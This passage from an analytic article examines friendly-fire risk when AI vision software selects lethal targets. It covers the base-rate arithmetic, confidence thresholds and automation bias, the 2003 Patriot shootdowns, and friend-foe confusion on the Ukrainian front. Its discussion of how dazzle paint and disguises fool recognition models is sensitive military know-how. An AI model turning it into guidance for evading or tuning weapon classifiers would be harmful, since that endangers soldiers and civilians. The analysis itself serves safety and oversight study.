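# Friendly-fire risk from false positives in AI-guided lethal targeting

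## How a wrong identification leads to a strike on one's own side

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack meant for the enemy that hits a force's own or allied troops instead. It happened long before computers, but some weapons now carry a camera and software that can recognize a vehicle or person in the image and steer the weapon into it. If the software misidentifies the object, or identifies it correctly but mistakes which side it belongs to, the weapon may strike friendly forces.

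A false positive occurs when the software reports an enemy target where there is none, including when it labels a friendly vehicle as an enemy. A false negative occurs when it misses an enemy target. False positives can lead directly to friendly fire, but false negatives can also lead to deaths, because a missed enemy tank can keep shooting.

Much of the current development comes out of the war in Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones whose pilots see through the drone's camera. Both sides also jam the radio link between pilot and drone, but onboard software can work without that link. Euromaidan Press reports in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that such software could also let one operator run several strikes at once, and from farther away. The outlet's sources added that many Ukrainians,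 and even Russians, are wary of the idea, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, had earlier observed that campaign groups mostly feared civilian deaths from autonomous weapons, while military leaders feared friendly fire as well.

### From a camera image to an attack

A recognition model processes a frame of drone video and marks the regions that probably contain an object of interest. This step, called detection, appears on screen as a bounding box, often a green rectangle around a vehicle. Cranny-Evans notes in *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* that videos of FPV strikes with such boxes became more common from early 2024, and that observers assume from the box alone that AI was used.

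The model then classifies the boxed region by giving it a label, such as tank, truck or person, from a list its developers trained it to use. Many models detect and classify in one pass, but it helps to consider the two steps separately because they go wrong in different ways.

The label comes with a confidence score, such as 89%. If the score is above the engagement threshold, the system treats the object as a target and the drone locks on. This means that software follows the patch of the picture containing the object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it until impact.

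A score of 89% can be read as an 89% chance of being right only if about 89% of the test objects with similar scores matched their label, and only if the tests resembled the place where the weapon will fly. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) gives an invented example of what happens otherwise. Coalition troops drive a Soviet-era T-72 tank, and the model, without malfunctioning, classes it as hostile with 89% confidence because it matches the enemy profiles in the training data.

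Scores also depend heavily on the picture. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels wide. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed the outlet his model's output on images of Russian combat vehicles. Vehicles in the background got lower percentages, and some nearer ones reached 90%. Hipp claimed that the model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure doesn't measure how often the model would label a Ukrainian vehicle as Russian, which is the rate that matters for friendly fire.

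### Three ways to hit a friend

The model may mistake clutter for a target. It draws a box around a wreck, a shed or a heap of branches, labels it "tank" and gives it a score above the threshold. The drone then attacks a place that nobody chose. If it is still over its own side's positions, there may well be friendly soldiers beside the object, even though none were inside the box.

The model may also correctly detect a vehicle or a soldier but get the side wrong, as with the T-72 above. Better detection makes this error more likely, since a model that finds more friendly vehicles has more chances to mislabel one.

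A drone may also lock onto a correctly identified enemy vehicle and then switch to a different one. The tracking software follows whatever patch of the image best resembles the previous one, so if the target passes behind smoke or drives close to another vehicle, the software may start following a nearby vehicle instead. If the two sides are close together, that vehicle may be friendly. The classifier made no mistake in this case, so a more accurate classifier would not necessarily prevent the error.

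The moving lock is an inference from how tracking works, not a documented incident, but weapons policy addresses a similar risk. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's search area are ones an operator selected. This precaution makes sense only because the seeker may home in on something else in that area.

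### Why recognising a tank is not recognising a side

A picture can show a tank's turret, but it usually doesn't show which side the tank is on. A model learns to recognise tanks from the features they share in its training pictures. If those tanks came from several armies, the label "tank" doesn't indicate which army a tank belongs to. The label "person" is even less informative. Ramos (2026), writing as a former US Army Ranger leader in *We Shot the Wrong People*, points out that computers compare arrays of pixels with statistical patterns. Soldiers also infer intent from behaviour and context.

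Developers can try to teach a model to tell sides apart directly, with labels such as "Russian tank". The model will then use whatever features go with that label in its training pictures, such as vehicle type, paint, markings and possibly the season. These clues work reasonably well unless both armies drive the same vehicles and wear similar uniforms, as they do in Ukraine. Paint and markings are also easy to change. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the Russians repainted their planes and put tyres on them to confuse recognition software. They wanted to cause false negatives, but friendly crews also repaint their vehicles and bolt things onto them, and a model that learned the old appearance may then fail to recognise them as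 friendly.

Armed forces have long used a method that does not depend on appearance. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send an electronic query that friendly aircraft and vehicles are equipped to answer with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the target is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friend's equipment may be broken or switched off. A drone that works from camera images alone gets no reply at all. Misidentification can also happen without a camera. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile.

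### Who chooses the target

How far an error travels down the chain depends on where a person stands in it.

Pilot-selected lock-on is the arrangement with the most human involvement. The pilot picks a target on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, and software steers the drone to it, even if the radio link fails. The Kyiv Independent calls this "last-mile targeting" and describes it as fairly standard in FPV drones. The software does not have to identify which side the target is on, because the pilot has already decided that, rightly or wrongly. If the lock moves to something else after the link is lost, the pilot cannot notice the change.

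In the middle arrangement, the machine searches for and proposes targets, and a human approves them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the Altius drones of the American company Anduril as an example. Anduril has marketed them as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The same drone can run in different modes, so the hardware alone does not determine how autonomous a weapon is. Just Security also warns that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

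Finally, the machine may select the target itself. A self-targeting drone flies to an area that people have chosen, then selects and attacks an object there without a human choosing that object. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish example from September 2026, in which the drone picked and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn. Euromaidan Press's interviewees said that no weapon yet did everything from navigation to strike. Later reports of combat use, including Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) and Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, make that claim hard to maintain. However, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, human oversight of engagement decisions remains critical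 in Ukraine. Some claims of autonomy also deserve suspicion. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that Western experts doubted both how automated Russia's Lancet-3 drone was and how reliably it recognised objects.

American policy classifies these arrangements a little differently. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, which covers the first two arrangements. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can still stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the common phrase "human in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to "out of the loop".

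The boundary is less clear when an operator selects a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks can count as a selected group, but a model of tank cannot. This distinction helps prevent friendly fire, because an instruction to attack any T-72 would include friendly ones. Just Security describes a hard case in which reconnaissance spots a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive is unclear about whether the drones should then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

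Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a person who must authorise each engagement is a natural fail-safe, because that person can halt the weapon after the first bad sign. Without one, a faulty weapon may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, or many weapons with the same flaw may fail together and cause what Scharre calls "mass fratricide". The second possibility is the worse one for small drones, because each carries only one warhead.

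A human check can fail as well. In 2009, in the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan, Ramos authorised his men to fire after every source he had, including radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team, indicated that the target was the enemy. Two Rangers were wounded. No autonomous weapon was involved. Software adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a hypothetical scenario in Small Wars Journal, operators with seconds to decide see a convoy flagged as hostile at 92% and approve a strike on their allies.

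### The same classifier in two different places

Suppose an area holds 20 enemy and 5 friendly vehicles, and a drone force attacks everything its software labels as a target. If the software detects vehicles but can't tell which side they belong to, the force will aim 5 of every 25 strikes, or 20%, at friendly vehicles.

Suppose the drones' classifier identifies a vehicle's side correctly 95% of the time, whether the vehicle is enemy or friendly. On average, it labels 19 of the 20 enemy vehicles and 0.25 of the 5 friendly vehicles as enemy. If the drones strike every vehicle labeled enemy, friendly vehicles take 0.25 of the 19.25 strikes, or 1.3%.

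With the numbers swapped, so that there are 5 enemy and 20 friendly vehicles, the same classifier on average identifies 4.75 enemy vehicles correctly and mistakes 1 friendly vehicle for an enemy. As a result, 17.4% of strikes hit a friendly vehicle.

| Vehicles in the area | Strikes on friends, detector blind to side | Strikes on friends, classifier 95% right about side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 enemy, 5 friendly | 20% | 1.3% |
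| 5 enemy, 20 friendly | 80% | 17.4% |

What changed is the base rate, the share of objects in the searched area that really are enemy targets. It fell from 80% to 20%. The general rule is easiest to see as a ratio:

friends struck ÷ enemies struck = (friends present ÷ enemies present) × (share of friends mislabelled ÷ share of enemies correctly labelled)

Testing a classifier can measure its error rates, but not the ratio of enemy to friendly vehicles it will encounter, which depends on where someone sends the drone. Each friendly vehicle runs the same 5% risk of being labelled "enemy" in both areas, but the second area has four times as many friendly vehicles and far fewer enemy ones. With identical software and pictures, the label is therefore right 98.7% of the time in the first area and 82.6% of the time in the second. This means a confidence score can't be read on its own as the probability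 that a vehicle is an enemy.

A human approver can bring the share of strikes on friends back down. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a system in which either the operator or the machine can block an attack on a protected object such as a hospital. Protection fails only when both mistake the object for an unprotected one. The same applies to friends. In the second area, suppose the operator approves nine in ten of the correct labels and only one in ten of the wrong ones. The share of strikes on friends drops from 17.4% to 2.3%. If automation bias leads the operator to approve half of the wrong labels, the share rises to 10.5%. The approver helps when their errors differ from the machine's, but a tired operator looking at the same few pixels may make many of the same errors.

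### Why long searches add errors

The vehicle example leaves out false alarms from clutter, which accumulate with search time. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in 333 seconds, so false alarms arrive about once every five and a half minutes. A twenty-minute search produces between three and four. Ten drones searching at once produce one roughly every 33 seconds.

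A pilot watching the screen can dismiss a false alarm, but a drone that attacks the first object above the detection threshold will strike it and end its flight. This is more likely when real targets are rare. Suppose real targets appear at random, once a minute on average, and the drone never misses one. It will then hit clutter in about 15% of flights. If real targets appear only once every ten minutes, at the same false-alarm rate, that rises to about 64%.

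In practice, false alarms are less evenly spaced than this. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a bush that resembles a truck may trigger the detector thirty times in one second and then never again. Designers can require a detection to persist over many frames before it counts. This removes detections that last only a few frames, but it does little about the bush and nothing about a friendly truck, which keeps looking like a truck for as long as the drone watches it.

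### What a higher threshold costs

Requiring a higher confidence score before an attack reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose a test includes 100 enemy and 100 friendly vehicles. At a threshold of 60%, the system classifies 95 of the enemy vehicles and 15 of the friendly ones as enemy targets. At 90%, it classifies only 60 enemy vehicles and 2 friendly ones as targets, which means 13 fewer false positives and 35 more false negatives. This trade-off is unavoidable because the scores of enemy and friendly vehicles overlap, and any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some of each.

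The benefit of raising the threshold depends on how well the scores separate enemy from friendly targets. If both armies drive the same tank and nothing visible tells them apart, enemy and friendly tanks get the same spread of scores, so a threshold that passes 60% of the enemy's tanks also passes 60% of the friendly ones. Raising it reduces attacks on both but doesn't change the share that hits friendly tanks. To lower that share, the system needs other information, such as a visible marking, a coded reply or a reliable report of where friendly units are.

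A stricter threshold also often delays the attack. Scores tend to rise as a vehicle fills more of the picture, so the drone must fly closer before it can attack, which gives the enemy more time to shoot it down or drive under the trees.

A threshold of 100% might prevent nearly all friendly fire, but it would leave an army with a drone that almost never attacks. The Department of Defense's definition of failure rules out that solution, because minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not "never engaging targets". The acceptable level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In practice, armies may well be under pressure to lower the threshold, because drones already often fail to spot targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces complained to Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in frontline trials often overlooked things a sharp-eyed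 pilot would spot, including Russian tanks in a field.

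## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The best-investigated cases of friendly fire by a weapon that classified its targets automatically involved the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks objects in the sky by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet on 23 March 2003, and Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

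Patriot used radar and rules, not machine vision. Its computer compared an object's flight with criteria that people had programmed in advance, then put a symbol on the operators' screen. The case still applies to camera-guided weapons because there too, software labels an object and a few people have a short time to accept or reject the label. The main difference is that nobody writes a trained model's criteria, so investigators can't look up afterwards which rule was too broad, as they could with Patriot.

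Patriot also had an easier task than a drone over a mixed front line, because it never had to tell a British jet from an Iraqi one. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. It was there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which have a fairly short range, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Both shootdowns began when the system reported a missile that did not exist.

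### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which presents the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, gives the fullest public account. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main (the pilot) and David Williams (the navigator).

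The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria have the same effect as a low engagement threshold. This part of the failure came from the computer, although people had chosen its criteria.

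Both the aircraft and the battery contributed to the IFF failure. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some faults of this kind did not show up in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted that as a contributory factor too, though a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in either mode.

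The crew had little other information. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped it recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying the track as hostile, so it did not provide an independent check on that classification.

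Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included too little on spotting false alarms. If the symbol had been correct, a crew that waited might have lost its radar and possibly been killed.

The American and British investigations emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. Another factor was the Tornado's route, which followed the return procedures exactly,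 because planners had written those procedures without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were. The British reading is more useful for judging automated weapons, because a broken transponder is an ordinary fault that a safe system must tolerate.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In the second incident, according to the Defense Science Board, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile system. The board's public summary gives the incident only one sentence. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed the radar. The board attributes no aircrew deaths to this incident. It did not publish what the IFF equipment did or how long the pilot had to decide, and its full report is classified. On these accounts, the Patriot system made the tracking error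 and the pilot decided to attack. A false positive can therefore endanger the side operating the weapon even if the weapon never fires.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the F/A-18 shootdown. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the human causes of the shootdowns. He explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

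After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

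The interceptor, a PAC-3, has its own seeker, which searches for the target as the missile gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that he died instantly and attributes the loss to two Patriots.

Hawley gives no decision time for this engagement and does not describe the jet's IFF. A working transponder might not have helped, since the track that started the engagement did not correspond to an aircraft. The machine played a larger part here than in the Tornado case because it produced the false track, launched the missile without a further decision and steered it into a different object. The last step resembles a drone's lock jumping from one vehicle to another. The human safeguard depended on one officer remembering which mode his batteries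 were in.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18, and argues that both crews did what the Army trained them to do.

### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements, of which two (18%) were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board's figures match: Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two coalition aircraft. It intercepted eight of the missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

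Eleven engagements are too few to reliably estimate how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war. If each engagement were an independent trial with the same risk, two out of eleven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. That assumption fails because commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown. The two failures also had different causes, so the sample contains only one example of each.

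Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, or some 4,500 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Although such errors were rare, friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot's engagements because the base rate of real targets was so low. To bring that share down to 1% with the same traffic, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft per roughly 450,000 sorties. These figures are rough because many sorties never came near a battery, while others passed several.

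The task force applied similar reasoning to IFF. With around 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board found three general shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises, and the task force remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be left to work largely on its own. Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor fit for the conditions in 2003, when there were nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

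Hawley traces the third problem to Patriot's origins. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable for Safeguard because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more objects are ambiguous. Studies that Hawley took part in before the system entered service in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance to units was not to use it.

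During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdown, and the Army came away confident. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned about relying on automation in air defence in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

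His explanation is a form of automation bias that doesn't depend on operators being careless. A crew that watches a system work correctly for weeks has less and less reason to check it. The crew also gets less practice at running an engagement by hand, so it is slower to understand a failure. The general who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training made this worse because it consisted largely of rote drills, which prepare a crew poorly for cases where the standard procedure gives the wrong answer.

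Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons without defining it clearly, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. This matters for any policy that relies on a human approver. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado formally made the decision to fire, but it had one minute to decide, lacked a wider picture of the situation and had been trained to trust the symbol on its screen.

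The two investigations disagree about how much operators can fix. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise, but he thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Hawley's objection is stronger than the board's recommendation in cases like the Tornado shootdown, where the crew had almost no information that the computer lacked.

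### What changed afterwards

The quickest and most drastic change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. The rule prevented further false positives, but it meant real missiles might get through, because getting permission often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows. In Hawley's view, this took Patriot out of the war. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and by luck Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping.

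Longer-term changes followed in both Britain and the United States. The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for all types of failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4 and for safe return corridors. The US Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of decisions, included similar incidents in its training and taught operators to question the system's classification.

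Hawley considered these changes incomplete in 2017. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

### USS Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

Many of the same conditions were present in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The cruiser was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other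 jet.

The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's team believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

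The technical failure was the loss of information that would have marked the jets as friendly. The Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, whereas the Patriot launcher that killed White fired because of a misunderstood mode setting. Navy investigators judged the captain's decision wrong in light of all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command. The investigators also blamed poor preparation, since the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. The IFF software problem affected other warships too. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use, and has started 15 training initiatives.

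In the largest loss of 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground-based battery. There is no official explanation for the misidentification, and public information still didn't fully explain it in late September, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). So far there is no basis for attributing any part of it to a machine. The same is true of a US F-16 lost near Oman on 4 December. Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*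 (2026) reports that sources familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter shot it down.

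## Telling Ukrainian and Russian forces apart on the same front

Distinguishing friend from foe is harder for drone software over the front in Ukraine than it was for Patriot, because the two armies share much of their equipment, dress alike and fight at close range. Both armies want this software, so both face the risk. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* dates both sides' growing push for machine vision to at least mid-2023. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that the ministry wants every drone on the front line to have these capabilities.

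Soldiers were already hitting their own side in the first months of the 2022 invasion. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a study by Zabrodskyi and colleagues for the British think tank RUSI, has a section headed "Russian Forces Are Prone to Fratricide". The study covers February to July 2022, so it is evidence of how easily friendly fire happens in this war, but not of what recognition software does.

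### The same vehicles on both sides

Both armies rely heavily on Soviet designs. According to Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, much of their equipment is the same type or derives from the same earlier designs. The two sides' equipment can be hard to tell apart except by national modifications and markings, especially at modern engagement ranges.

Western vehicles are a better clue, but mainly for Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* infers that the maker of the Lancet drone has collected many images of Western-made equipment as well as Ukrainian systems. A Russian model can reasonably label an American armoured vehicle as Ukrainian based on its type, but a Ukrainian model can't label a T-72 as Russian on the same basis.

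Captured vehicles make even the good clues less reliable. A photograph in Militarnyi's *The London-based Royal United Services Institute named the lessons* shows a Ukrainian convoy with captured Russian tanks in 2022. A Ukrainian drone can't tell such a tank from one still in Russian hands by its build. Only fresh paint or a marking could show that its crew is now Ukrainian. Russian soldiers driving a captured Western vehicle would face the same risk of being misidentified by Russian drones.

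Much of the targeting software doesn't distinguish Ukrainian forces from Russian ones. The Ukrainian module ZIR detects targets for strike drones. CSIS lists its categories as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks, with no separate categories for Ukrainian and Russian forces. Russian software seems to work similarly. In *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, the Ukrainian military-technology expert Serhii Beskrestnov describes Russian neural networks that recognise vehicles, railway infrastructure and warehouses.

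Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a human, but that the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one "has not been solved".

### Markings and uniforms

Soldiers on both sides have tried to make their forces easier to tell apart with paint and tape. Janes describes spray-painted markings on Russian vehicles and fluorescent armbands on Ukrainian soldiers. The best-known marking is the Russian "Z". Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, named the "Z" and forest green as clear signals for recognition software. His comments appear in *ზებრას შეფერილობის სატვირთო მანქანები*, an article from Radio Tavisupleba, the Georgian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL).

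Forest green paint is a poor clue to which army a vehicle belongs to, since either army can use it. A painted Z is a good clue that a vehicle is Russian, but mud can cover it, the camera may see only an unmarked side, and Russian crews may use another letter or none. If Ukrainians capture a vehicle and use it before repainting it, the Z wrongly identifies it as Russian.

A missing mark, like a missing IFF reply, is weak evidence that a vehicle is hostile. Suppose a road carries ten friendly and ten enemy trucks, and the drones' cameras can see the friendly marking on only six of the friendly trucks. If drones strike every truck except those six, 4 of their 14 strikes (29%) hit friendly trucks, compared with 50% if there were no markings. The marking helps, but it would have to be visible nearly all the time for trucks without a visible marking to be safe to attack.

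Soldiers are even harder to tell apart because their markings are small. If an FPV camera spreads a 120-degree view evenly over 640 pixels, a man 1.8 metres tall is about 11 pixels high from 50 metres, which may be enough to detect a person. At that distance, an armband 10 centimetres wide is less than one pixel across. It reaches two pixels only when the drone is about 15 metres away, which at 100 km/h leaves roughly half a second before impact. A better camera or a zoom lens would show more detail at the same distance, but cheap drones often have neither.

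A drone manufacturer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, in *Robot war is delayed*, that FPV cameras aren't good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres. Bondar pointed out that most of Ukraine's accumulated footage also comes from cheap analogue cameras. A model trained on that footage can't learn to tell soldiers apart by armbands the cameras didn't resolve.

More visible markings, such as brighter armbands, also make soldiers easier for the enemy to see, and the enemy can copy them. If Ukrainian drones spared every vehicle with a certain white symbol, Russian crews would have good reason to paint it on their trucks.

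Markings may work better between machines that fly close together. CSIS suggests that Russia's V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, may recognise others of its type by distinctive markings on their wings. CSIS calls this an inference from images and observed behaviour. Even if the inference is right, spotting wing markings on a nearby drone is much easier than finding an armband on a man in a trench.

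### Mud, nets, heat and deliberate disguise

Crews also change the shape of their vehicles. Netting breaks up the outline of a tank, and a metal cage built against drones can hide the turret, which is one of the best clues to its model. If a Ukrainian developer has trained software to tell Ukrainian variants from Russian ones by such details, a cage may hide the ones it needs. CSIS reports that both armies also use advanced camouflage and decoys, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery.

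Thermal cameras see through some of this, but they record heat instead of visible colour, so a coloured armband or painted letter can disappear if it gives off about as much heat as the surface around it. The thermal camera on the X10D, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently or is abandoned. That reduces strikes on wrecks, but a warm engine doesn't show which side is using the vehicle.

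Russia has used the most striking disguises, repainting aircraft after Operation Spiderweb and trucks in 2026. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes white patterns painted over the trucks' usual dark green, often even on the wheels and tyres.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, thinks this can work for a while. He told RFE/RL that a person easily sees through the disguise, but developers would need to retrain a classifier on thousands of images of such trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes a more sceptical Russian Telegram channel, Military Informant, which thinks the stripes probably won't affect current algorithms. According to an expert comment in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered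 in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the answer depends partly on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. None of these opinions came with measured results.

The Russians paint their trucks to cause false negatives, but countermeasures could increase friendly fire. One countermeasure is to train a model to ignore paint and rely on shape. It would then find striped Russian trucks again, but it would lose one of the few visible features that can separate them from Ukrainian trucks of the same design. If a model instead learns stripes as a sign of the enemy, that sign becomes unreliable once Ukrainians capture a striped truck or paint stripes on their own.

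### Learning from footage of the enemy

Training data may make the problem worse. Drone crews mostly film the enemy, so the footage used to train a model may include few friendly vehicles.

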